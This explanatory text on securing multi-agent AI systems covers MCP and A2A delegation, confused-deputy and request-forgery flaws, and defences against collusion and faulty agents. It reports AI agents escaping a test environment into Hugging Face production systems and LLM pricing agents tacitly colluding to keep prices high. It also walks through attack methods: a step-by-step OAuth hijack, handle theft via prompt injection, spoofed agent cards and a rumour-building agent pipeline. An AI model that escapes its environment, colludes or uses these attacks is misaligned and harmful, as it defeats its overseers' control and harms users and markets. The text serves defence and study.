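Fixed formats therefore turn an injection problem into a data fabrication problem. That is an improvement, because a receiver can check a version number against the maintainers' signed release list more easily than it can judge a paragraph of prose. But fixed formats also keep agents from explaining doubts. A reading agent that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't add that the page looks forged unless the designers provided a field for it.

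### Limiting what tainted text can trigger

The remaining defence limits the damage from hostile text that gets through. Its simplest form gives each agent only the tools its role requires. In Paul and Nandy's test, this eliminated every attack that relied on an agent gaining extra powers. With all four of their defences in place, including a monitor that caught 84% of cascading attacks, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

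Restricting tools by role would not stop the attack on the software team, though. The reading agent can't install anything, but it can pass the request to an agent that can. A stricter system marks all outside text as *tainted*, along with everything that agents derive from it. Before any sensitive action, an ordinary program checks whether tainted text influenced the decision. If it did, the program blocks the action or asks the user. The mark follows the text from agent to agent, so the planning agent's order to install the patch would still be tainted by the web page.

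Taint spreads quickly. Once the planning agent has read one web summary, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that summary, so a strict rule would stop the team from doing anything important without the user's permission. A user who receives 50 such requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. Designers can reduce the number by letting tainted text trigger harmless actions, such as running tests on an isolated machine, and requiring permission only for installing software, deleting files or sending data out.

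Isolation alone does not protect valuable data on the isolated machine. Triedman and colleagues also tried to steal personal data from Crew AI teams, which does not require escaping from an isolated environment. With GPT-4o in every role, they succeeded in 37% of runs when the attack came from a local file and 27% when it came from a web page.

The rule can be looser for actions that reduce risk, as with unconfirmed reports at a blind corner. An agent can postpone installing a patch just because a web page claims the patch is malicious, but it should not install one just because a page claims it is safe and urgent.

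## Delegated authority and the protocols that connect agents of different owners

A company that runs a team of agents can decide in advance which agent may install software and which may only read. When the agents belong to different companies, no single owner knows what each agent is allowed to ask for.

*Delegation* means that one agent gives another a task and some of the authority needed to do it. An employee's assistant might ask a travel agency's agent to book a flight and let it spend the employer's money. The agency's agent also has powers of its own, such as access to other customers' bookings, and the request should not let the employee use them.

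If it did, the agency's agent would be a confused deputy, like the coding agent that ran an attacker's installer. This can also happen without any mistake by a language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a go-between server that connects many AI programs to an outside service, such as an online calendar, and always presents itself to the calendar under the same name:

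1. A user approves the go-between once, and the calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a program of its own with the go-between and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks, and the calendar service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen.
4. The go-between sends the resulting login code to the attacker's program, which can now act as the user.

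The calendar service correctly recognised the go-between, which the user had approved, but nobody had approved the attacker's program. To prevent this, the guidance requires the go-between to ask the user about each program separately.

### How an agent reaches a tool through MCP

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to replace custom-built connections between AI programs and tools. Ten programs and 20 tools would need up to 200 custom connectors, but only 30 pieces of software if all of them follow one standard. An exchange has five steps:

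1. *Discovery.* The agent contacts an MCP server, the program that offers the tools, and can ask which versions and features it supports.
2. *Description.* The server lists its tools and the inputs that each one takes.
3. *Authentication.* If access is restricted, the server refuses the first request and tells the agent where to get permission. The user logs in there and approves, and the agent receives an *access token*, a string that works like a key to that server.
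4. *Task.* The agent sends the name of a tool, the inputs and the token.
5. *Result.* The server returns the result or asks for something that is missing, such as a confirmation. In that case the agent repeats the request with the answer attached.

### One request across three owners

Agent2Agent connects an agent to another agent that has its own plans and tools. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. The client agent does not see the remote agent's reasoning, memory or tools. This lets competing firms work together without exposing their systems, but the client cannot check how the remote agent uses what it receives.

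Suppose Maya asks her employer's assistant to book a return flight to Lisbon for no more than €400. The assistant fetches the travel agency's *agent card*, a file at a fixed address on the agency's website. The card lists the skills of the agency's agent, its network addresses and the login methods it accepts. The assistant obtains credentials separately, attaches them to its request and describes the trip in ordinary text. The agency's agent opens a task with an identifying number and a status that the assistant can follow. It then finds a suitable flight and delegates the booking to an airline's agent in the same way. Each task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the booking succeeds, the agents pass the ticket back to Maya.

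The messages may mention everything that Maya asked for, but the receiving agents can verify very little of it.

| | What Maya decided | What the agency's agent can verify | What the airline's agent can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The request is hers | It came from her employer's assistant | It came from the agency's agent |
| Purpose | One return flight to Lisbon | Nothing beyond the text | Nothing beyond the text |
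| Limit | €400 | Nothing beyond the text | Nothing beyond the text |

A2A authenticates each pair of neighbouring agents separately, so the origin is lost at the second handover. The purpose is stated only in prose. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that a task has no field for its objective and a message has no field for the skill that the sender wants to use. The paper comes from AGNTCY, a project that develops an identity service for agents and so has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one is visible in the specification's list of fields. The €400 limit is also stated only in prose. If the agency's agent leaves it out of its message, or a hostile web page leads that agent to book a €700 fare, the airline's agent has no signed limit to compare with the price.

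A2A lets an agent ask for more authority. The airline's agent can pause its task and report that it needs permission to charge a card. The agency's agent and then the assistant can pause their own tasks and pass the request on until it reaches Maya. If she sends her card details back along the chain, every agent on the way can read them. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending credentials over a separate secure channel, directly to the agent that needs them.

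Even then, the protocol does not define what Maya's approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it. The working draft of the next version does forbid agents to treat the pause itself as permission. It also forbids them to assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages on the same task, unless the issuer, the agent's own software or an agreed extension provides for it.

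### What the specifications require

Both specifications distinguish between what developers must do, what they should do unless they have a good reason not to, and what they may do. The table draws on the A2A specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and the list of changes in MCP's July revision.

| | MCP, revision of 28 July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing abilities | Servers must answer a discovery request, which agents may skip | Agents must make a card available |
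| Proving who wrote the description | Servers should state their own name | Signing is optional, and clients should check a signature before trusting a card |
| Checking the caller | Optional. Where web-based servers use it, every request must carry a token | Agents must check every request against the login rules they have declared |
| Limiting the caller | The server defines named permissions, such as reading files | Agents must check permissions, but each sets its own rules |
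| Passing credentials on | Servers must reject tokens issued for other services and must not forward them | Credentials for a paused task should go directly to the agent that asked |

MCP's ban on forwarding tokens prevents a server from using a customer's token elsewhere. As a result, a database behind the server usually receives only the server's own credentials. If the operator wants the database's records to show that a query came from Maya, the operator has to pass her identity to the database separately.

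The split between "must" and "may" matters because attackers can look for systems that left out the optional parts. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services open to the public internet. Some may be public on purpose, such as a weather service, so the scan does not show how many are unsafe.

### The revision of 28 July 2026

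Until July, an agent and an MCP server began with a handshake and then shared a *session*, a continuing connection that the server identified by a number. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both. Every request now carries the protocol version and the agent's capabilities, so any of an operator's machines can answer it without a record of earlier requests. Web requests must also include the operation and the tool name in their headers, which lets a security gateway block a tool without reading the rest of the message.

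Several changes closed gaps in the login process. When a response names the authorisation server, an agent must now check that name, so that an attacker cannot trick it into confusing two servers. It must not reuse credentials from one server with another. The revision also discourages servers from letting unknown programs register themselves automatically, which was one of the conditions for the calendar attack. Programs should instead identify themselves by a web address that holds their details. Automatic registration still works, however, because deprecated features remain available for at least twelve months.

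The new method creates a smaller risk of its own. The authorisation server has to fetch a web address that an unknown program supplied, and an attacker could supply the address of a private system inside the operator's network. MCP's guidance recommends blocking such addresses.

The most disputed change concerns memory. A server that has to store something between requests, such as a shopping basket, now gives the agent a *handle*, a string that the agent sends back with later requests. In announcing the revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it as an advantage that the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. Kale objects that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation can steal the handle. For example, a prompt injection in a support ticket could get the agent to reveal it.

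A stolen handle is useful only if the server accepts it from anyone. MCP's guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends, but does not require, tying each handle to the user who received it. If Maya's basket is stored under her verified identity, an attacker who logs in as somebody else and presents her handle gets nothing. Session numbers could also be stolen before the revision, but handles now pass through text that a model reads.

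### What an attacker can do without breaking the rules

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined whether A2A would be secure if everybody followed it perfectly. They used a language model to turn the specification into 929 formal statements, and combined these into a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 ways to move between them. They searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that violate one of the specification's own security goals. They assumed an attacker who has valid credentials, obeys every rule and uses all optional protections, including signed cards.

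Lotfi and colleagues confirmed 11 weaknesses. In one, an attacker adds a task to another customer's *context*, the label that groups related tasks. The attacker can then see material from earlier tasks and influence later ones. Agents must check who may read a task, but the researchers found no rule that ties a context to its owner. In another, a dishonest go-between can collect the credentials that others send through it, because agents further along cannot check on whose behalf it acts.

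The method's precision was 73.3%, which matches 11 confirmed findings out of 15 candidates. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map, it proposed nine attacks, all of which broke a rule. The analysis covers the specification, not running systems, so developers may already have closed some of these gaps with checks that A2A does not require. Lotfi and colleagues reported the two most serious findings to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes.

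Benchmarks can show how such attacks affect real agents. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) compares several benchmarks that test protocols, including A2ASecBench, built for A2A. It classifies the tasks in all the earlier benchmarks as bounded series of steps, so they are better suited to showing that an attack works than to showing what happens much later in a long project.

### False claims in agent cards

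An agent writes its own card, and the protocol cannot verify the skills listed there. In a 2025 demonstration, the security firm Trustwave gave a rogue agent a card that exaggerated its abilities, and the model that assigned the work picked that agent over legitimate ones. The rogue agent could then read the user's data and return false results.

Ghumare describes two other attacks that Palo Alto Networks identified. In the first, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the network address, so that tasks go to the attacker. In the second, the card's description contains a prompt injection, which reaches the client's model when the model compares agents.

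A signature would expose the altered address if the client checked the signature against the real owner's key. It would not expose false claims by the owner, just as a car's signature does not show that its reported position is correct. To detect false claims, clients would need other evidence, such as test tasks, references from other customers or an approved list. A2A has no standard registry that could provide such evidence.

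Signatures would not yet help most organisations. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that published an agent card in August, but a standard client could read only ten of the cards.

### The flaw that Google and JPMorgan fixed

Some MCP servers have had a more ordinary vulnerability called *server-side request forgery*. These servers fetch whatever web address an agent supplies. If the server does not check where the address leads, somebody who steers the agent can make the server contact a private system that outsiders cannot reach directly. The server is then a confused deputy, because it uses its position inside the network on behalf of an outsider.

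In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had corrected the flaw after hearing from an independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin. The five were Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Mohiuddin said five US federal servers still had unresolved findings.

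Google's advisory for CVE-2026-14540 concerns versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. The program did not check the IP address it was about to contact or limit redirects, which forward a request from one address to another. An attacker could therefore use a manipulated path to make it contact internal systems. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10. Google added lists of permitted and forbidden addresses and a check against names that point to a harmless address during inspection and to an internal one afterwards.

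At JPMorgan, a server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One accepted only approved websites, but the other accepted any address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

Mohiuddin calls the pattern "protocol pivoting" and argued in May that it was structural, because a system in which agents pass addresses to servers invites developers to trust input that an attacker may control. If so, teams with no shared code or owner should make the same mistake independently, and by October several had. The attacker doesn't need an account on the server. Hostile text that the agent reads elsewhere may be enough to make it send the request with its own valid credentials.

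MCP's guidance treats request forgery as a familiar web flaw and refers developers to general advice on preventing it. The guidance focuses on the reverse case, in which a malicious server tricks an agent's software into contacting an internal address, but the defences are largely the same. Google's fix would have been much the same on an ordinary website. Independent teams have also made this mistake on websites for many years, so its repetition alone does not show that MCP causes it.

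The five cases do not show how common the flaw is, because one researcher went looking for it and the reports omit the number of servers without it. JPMorgan's case suggests that the flaw is avoidable under MCP, since Amazon's version of the same server had no such tool. The flaw therefore seems old, but language-model agents give attackers a new way to reach it. That is a good reason to search MCP servers for it now instead of waiting for a new kind of defence.

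### Credentials that fit the task

A token that gives the agency's agent full access to the employer's travel account is much more dangerous than one that allows a single booking. AGNTCY distinguishes *standing authority*, which an agent has whatever it is working on, from *task-bound authority*, which ends with the task. Its service already enforces standing rules, such as which tools an agent may use and which need a person's approval, but task-bound credentials are still at the design stage.

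AGNTCY cites an OpenAI evaluation to support the distinction. Agents with the legitimate goal of solving a security benchmark found an unknown flaw, escaped their test environment and reached production systems at the AI company Hugging Face. No outsider had given them a hostile instruction. A credential tied to the benchmark would not have fixed the flaw, but it can limit what an agent can do once it departs from its owner's intent.

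A short lifetime also limits the damage from a stolen token. If a token is valid for ten minutes, a thief has at most ten minutes to use it. The token can also be tied to a private key that the holder must prove it has, so a copied token is useless by itself. With short lifetimes, however, long tasks need frequent renewals, and an outage at the issuer could stop all of them.

### Authority that can only shrink

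Narrow credentials do not help if the agent that receives them can pass on more than it got. Each handover should therefore keep or reduce the authority. If A₀ is what Maya allowed, and A₁ and A₂ are what the agency's agent and the airline's agent receive, the rule is:

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is contained in what is on its right. Maya might allow one return flight to Lisbon for up to €400, to be booked by six o'clock. The agency's agent finds a €380 fare and permits the airline's agent to charge that amount once. The agency's agent could not permit a €700 charge, even if the agency had a €50,000 credit line with the airline.

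The airline has to check the payment against this permission, not the agency's general rights. Otherwise the agency's agent could still become a confused deputy by using its credit line for a request that Maya never made. The rule still allows bad decisions within the limit, such as buying a €390 flight with two changes when a direct one costs €200.

A2A lets developers add extra fields through extensions, and AGNTCY proposes one in which the sender names the operation it wants. The receiver would treat this field as a restriction the sender has accepted. For example, if the field names a flight search but the message text asks for a purchase, the receiver should refuse or ask for approval. The receiver should not treat the field as proof that the sender has permission, because an attacker could then get any permission by naming the operation in the field.

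### Carrying the origin along

*Provenance* is a record of where a request came from and whom it passed through. AGNTCY's sketch of a task credential lists the person who approved the action, each agent in the chain, the task number, the permitted action, the system it applies to and an expiry time. The issuer signs all of this. With such a credential, the airline could verify that Maya had approved the charge and that the agency's agent was acting for her employer's assistant.

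Maya's wish to attend a conference in Lisbon would remain ordinary text. A payment system can check whether €380 is less than €400, but it cannot reliably judge whether a particular flight serves her purpose. A person approving a paused task can, if the request shows both the original goal and the exact action. The same record also reveals to the airline who employs Maya and which agency her company uses, so greater accountability again reduces privacy.

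### Taking authority back

Maya may cancel her trip while three agents are working on it. A2A has an operation for cancelling a task, but it can fail if the task has already finished or does not support cancellation at that stage. A2A also does not define how to revoke her approval for the agents further down the chain.

Each service can ask the issuer before every important action whether the permission still holds. AGNTCY's service applies its rules at each call, so a changed rule can take effect on the next one. Checking every time adds a delay and makes the issuer a point of failure. Alternatively, credentials can expire quickly, but a cancelled one will still work for a short period. A booking agent is online whenever it works, so it can easily check a €380 payment, whereas cars need long revocation lists because they may be offline for days. Neither method can reverse a payment that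 has already gone through.

Few experiments show how well such remedies work together. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 evaluations of multi-agent security, of which 42 tested an attack or a failure. Only 16 of those 42 also tested a defence.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used advice on software security, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. Two directly concern delegation: the abuse of identities and privileges, and insecure communication between agents. The recommended protections include permissions limited to one task and a short time, separate identities for agents, and authenticated messages. The list helps developers find what they have overlooked, but it does not define a common format for two companies to exchange such permissions.

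In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols for AI agents. In a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation published the same month, its cybersecurity centre asked companies how to identify agents, show on whose behalf they act, limit their access and keep records that link an action to the responsible party. These are largely the questions that A2A leaves to implementers. The concept paper collects proposals but does not require anyone to adopt them.

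### One open standard or several

The best security argument for a single open standard is that one repair can reach many systems. When MCP tightened its login rules in July 2026, all four of its main software kits supported the new version the same day. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of MCP kits had by then passed 400 million a month. With 50 private formats, 50 teams would have to find and fix the same problem. An open standard is also easier for outsiders to examine. Lotfi and colleagues could search A2A for weaknesses only because its specification is public.

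A flaw in a common standard also affects everyone who relies on it. The 11 weaknesses in A2A affect every system that relies on the specification alone, however carefully its developers follow it. Changing a standard takes time. A2A's JavaScript kit did not support version 1.0 until 22 July, four months after the specification, and older versions remain in use. Two firms with a private agreement could require signed cards and strict spending limits immediately, without waiting for a committee or 150 other organisations.

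Those two firms can do the same on top of the open standard, because A2A allows extensions. But a third firm may not understand the extensions, and then Maya's limit is lost when the task passes to that firm. Limits on delegated authority would therefore be more useful in the core standard than as an optional extension. Developers could start with actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and leave simple searches as they are.

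## When agreement counts as evidence: collusion, shared errors and faulty members

A company could guard against bad payments by releasing money only if at least two of three agents approve. Similarly, a car may accept that an obstacle exists because several other cars report it. In both cases, agreement is good evidence only if the agents are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Agents that talk to one another, run on the same model or read the same web page often make the same mistake.

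### What three votes are worth

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%. If, half the time, all three instead copy their answer from one source that is also wrong 10% of the time, voting doesn't reduce errors in those cases, and the overall error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%.

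| | Independent errors | All copy one source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Majority of 11 is wrong | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| Three agents agree unanimously | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| A unanimous answer from three agents is wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

When agents copy answers, adding more agents soon stops helping, because 11 agents that copy a false answer are as wrong as one. Their unanimous answers are also about 40 times as likely to be wrong as those of agents that make independent errors. Copying agents agree more often, so a user who judges groups by how often their members agree would prefer the less reliable group.

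### Why agents agree

In *explicit collusion*, agents follow a common plan. Suppose three cars can see the road behind a building, and one attacker controls two of them. Those two report the same non-existent stopped lorry, with matching positions and sizes, while the third reports an empty road. A majority vote would accept the lorry as real, and a consistency check between vehicles may penalise the honest car.

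In *tacit coordination*, agents adjust to one another's visible actions without exchanging messages or agreeing on anything. In *correlated error*, agents that aren't coordinating make the same mistake because they share a model, a source or a set of instructions.

| | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | Two hacked cars report the same phantom lorry | Exclude the cars involved and limit how many identities one party can control |
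| Tacit coordination | Two pricing agents stop undercutting each other | Change what the agents can see or what they gain by coordinating |
| Correlated error | Three agents believe the same false web page | Use different sources and models, and count sources instead of agents |

Collusion, shared errors and faulty members may produce results that look the same, but the wrong remedy achieves little. Expelling an agent that honestly believed a false web page leaves in place the other agents that read it, and giving two hacked cars different perception software does not stop their common owner from lying. Message logs may not show which case it is, because compromised agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless, as Yang and colleagues point out.

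### True reports, unsupported conclusions

An attacker can cause correlated errors without stating anything false. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with tweets about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. They used only tweets that an existing dataset labelled as true or as not being rumours. One agent used these tweets to draft a story that hinted at a chosen rumour. A second split the story into posts and put them in a suggestive order, and a third checked the facts and sent weak drafts back. The posts then appeared under several fake accounts, as if from unconnected people.

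In one case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene as the attack began and later reported his death. Five analyst agents read the posts separately, and all five accepted that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

Across all six events, analysts accepted the rumour in 74.4% of cases with eight proprietary models and 70.6% with six open-weight ones. The rate ranged from 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku to 42.4% for the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may accept it less often. More reasoning may not lower the rate, since telling two of the models to reason step by step raised it by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points.

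Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so the study measured how often analysts accepted unsupported claims, some of which may have been true. Some of the analysts' inferences also went only slightly beyond the posts. For the Germanwings air crash, the posts mentioned the loss of the radar signal and then the time 9:39, and the analyst concluded that the signal was lost at 9:39, as many human readers would have.

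*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same research group, examined whether a group decision corrects such errors. Majority votes of five analysts still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A judge that read the original posts as well as the analysts' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The analysts had not influenced one another, but all five ran on the same model and read the same posts. Independent errors would not have made the vote reliable either. If five analysts are each independently wrong 74% of the time, the majority is wrong 89% of the time.

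Hu and colleagues therefore propose checking the evidence instead of counting opinions. Their "Grounded Monitor" raises an alarm when a set of posts strongly promotes a claim that no single post, if accurate, would establish. It flagged 144 of 158 misleading sets of posts but only 7 of 158 ordinary sets about the same events. When four models received the monitor's assessment, their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

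The monitor does not combine posts, so it misses claims that follow from two posts together. When the researchers used the same method to build sets of posts around claims that were not rumours, the monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of the sets. A team that relied on the monitor alone would doubt many sound conclusions, including those reached by combining what different agents know, which is one of the main reasons to have a team.

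### High prices without a single message

Preventing agents from talking does not guarantee that they act independently. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was a machine.

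The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, which is the level at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price. The first set stressed profit, and the firms' combined profits came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn. The second set led to lower prices than the first. It pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually means more sales, which agents with the first set also knew when the researchers asked them. A regulator who read the two sets of instructions would have had little reason to suspect either.

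The agents may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Nearly all the sentences in their notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them. When the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence of this kind, the agent set substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut with lower prices for several rounds, which makes undercutting less attractive. The list of past prices therefore worked as a shared channel, although nobody had designed it as one.

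The latest version of the study, from August 2026, reports the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the market between them, again without instructions to do so or direct communication.

What the agents can see also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market for identical products in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price every round, using the full history of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most. High prices do not require language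 either, since one conventional learning algorithm kept prices near the maximum when it played against a copy of itself.

Bichler and colleagues avoid calling this collusion because the word has a specific meaning in competition law. The distinction matters for remedies because there may be no agreement for an investigator to find.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a remedy that does not depend on finding one. In their simulated markets, two firms chose how much of several products to sell, under one of three conditions:

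- The agents had no rules against collusion.
- The agents' instructions contained a written ban on collusion.
- Public rules set out penalties and a way back to good standing. One program looked for signs of collusion in the market results, and another applied the penalties.

In 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced rules. A written ban alone did not reliably reduce it. The agents apparently responded much more to consequences than to a prohibition.

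The size of the improvement is uncertain because the enforcement program and the study both used market patterns as signs of collusion. Agents might have learned to avoid those patterns while coordinating in some other way. A real regulator would also have to distinguish firms that divide up a market from firms that specialise for ordinary reasons.

Agents that review one another's work could have an incentive to be lenient. If one agent's strict review of another's code leads to a strict review in return, both may learn to approve everything. Instructing them to review strictly may not prevent this, but random checks by an outside reviewer could discourage lenient reviews.

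### How many faulty members a group can survive

The two hacked cars told everyone the same lie. A member can also tell some members one thing and others the opposite, so that honest members act on conflicting information. Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a *Byzantine fault*, after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

A commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

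- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

Without signed messages, n generals can meet both conditions despite f traitors only if n ≥ 3f + 1. It takes four generals to tolerate one traitor, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three.

Lecture slides from Imperial College London show why three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. In the example, the first lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant claims that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the commander may instead be a traitor who sent each lieutenant a different order. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so must attack in both. By the same reasoning, if the commander is the traitor,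 the second lieutenant must follow the order to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

Larger groups fail for the same reason when a third of their members are traitors. Suppose six generals could always cope with two traitors. Then three generals could cope with one traitor, with each general playing the parts of two of the six. Since three generals cannot cope with one traitor, six cannot always cope with two.

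Adding a fourth general solves the problem when there is one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones each still have two correct versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. With seven generals and two traitors, the lieutenants must also pass on what they heard from one another. The original method then needs 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages to agree on a single order.

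Signatures change the result because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants discover this when they compare orders, and the loyal ones can all follow the same fallback rule, such as retreating. If nobody can forge signatures, loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. Both versions assume that messages arrive and that a general can tell when one is missing. Cars cannot count on this, because a building can block a radio signal.

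Neither condition of the guarantee requires the order to be a good one, so seven agents that have all read the same false web page can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Signatures do not prevent this. If four of seven members sign false votes, the honest members can agree on exactly which votes everyone cast, and the false answer still wins.

The limit on traitors also offers little protection if one party can add members at will. Suppose a group of seven has two dishonest members, the most it can tolerate without signatures. If the attacker adds one identity, three of the eight members are dishonest, but a group of eight can still tolerate only two. Adding identities in this way, called a Sybil attack, can break the guarantee without corrupting any honest member.

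### Picking the answer closest to the others

Generals can count identical orders, but language-model agents rarely word an answer the same way. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose a way to compare answers by meaning. In their system, a manager splits a job into parts and gives each part to a group of agents, which work on it separately. The manager then uses a rule called SecMAS to pick one answer:

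1. Another model turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The manager calculates how similar each answer is to every other.
3. If there are m answers and at most f are malicious, each answer's score is its total similarity to the m − f − 2 answers closest to it.
4. The answer with the highest score wins.

With ten agents and f set to 2, each answer needs support from six others. Two attackers can support each other, but each attacker's answer must still resemble five honest answers to score well.

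The researchers tested SecMAS, a way of combining agents' answers, on 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news. In each task, two of the ten agents in one group were malicious and refined their false answers by testing them on a copy of the system. These attackers succeeded in up to 100% of cases against other ways of combining answers, but in at most 2% against SecMAS, even when they knew its rule and could read the honest agents' answers. Their success rate also stayed very low when three of the ten agents were malicious.

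Wang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy. Without an attack, SecMAS scored between 0.88 and 0.90 for similarity to the correct solution, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the five other methods scored between 0.88 and 0.91. Each average came from only five runs, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

The paper also proves a guarantee that applies when 2f < m − 1, which allows up to four malicious agents out of ten. Roughly, if the honest answers all have a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct one, the chosen answer has a similarity above 1 − C²ε, where

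C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1))

Similarity here runs from −1 to 1. With two malicious agents out of ten, C² is about 10, so the error can be about ten times the honest agents' own. With four, it can be 25 times as large. A score of 0.89 in the accuracy tests corresponds to a similarity of 0.78, or an ε of 0.22. If the answers to individual parts of a job were no closer than that, the theorem's guaranteed minimum would fall below −1, the lowest possible similarity, and so would guarantee nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SecMAS than the theorem.

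SecMAS can tolerate a larger share of attackers than the generals because it relies on an honest manager that receives every answer, so no agent can tell different members different things. But the defence fails if an attacker controls the manager.

The designer also has to choose f without knowing how many agents are malicious. SecMAS became vulnerable when the researchers set f to 1 and there were two attackers. They recommend setting f to m/2 − 1, where m is the number of agents, so four for a group of ten, because higher values barely affected accuracy in their tests.

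The tests show little about correlated errors. Without an attack, the evaluators marked no SecMAS solution wrong, so the honest agents apparently found the tasks easy. If eight of ten honest agents had believed the same false web page, SecMAS would probably have chosen their wrong answer and rejected the two correct ones as outliers. Using agents built on different models reduces this risk, but only if they also consult different sources.

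### Judge first, then talk

Discussion can correct errors by giving agents facts they lacked. It also makes their later agreement much weaker evidence, because one persuasive agent may have convinced the rest. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) measured both effects in groups that had to work out the truth from evidence split among their members. Discussion raised the share of groups with a correct majority by 10.83 percentage points when all members were honest. When one member was a deceiver, it raised the share with a false majority by 15.83 points, mainly because groups that had been undecided shifted to a false majority.

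Agents can keep some of the benefit of both approaches by judging first and talking afterwards:

1. Each agent works alone and records its answer, its evidence and the source of that evidence.
2. A program reveals all the records at the same time, so no agent can adjust its answer to an earlier one.
3. The agents discuss the question. Any agent that changes its answer names the fact that persuaded it.
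4. The agents answer again, and the user can see both sets of answers.

Suppose three agents have to decide whether the software patch from the earlier example is genuine. Two say yes and cite the same web page. The third says no, because the patch is missing from the maintainers' signed release list. The vote is two to one in favour, but each side has only one source, and the release list is the better one. If the agents had talked first, the third might never have mentioned the list, just as agents in Anthropic's voting experiment often kept private facts to themselves.

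Agents should still share their private evidence after the first round, even if they already agree. In that experiment the shared facts were misleading, so separate first votes could easily have been unanimous and wrong. The agents' second answers may be better informed, but the user should treat them as one joint judgement instead of several independent ones.

If agents judge before they see one another's answers, they can't copy each other, but they can still share errors that come from a common source. The analysts who read the misleading tweets had judged separately, and most of them were still wrong. When an agent changes its mind, naming the fact that changed it helps only if someone can check that fact. For an expensive or irreversible decision, one agent could stay out of the discussion and compare the final answer with the original sources.

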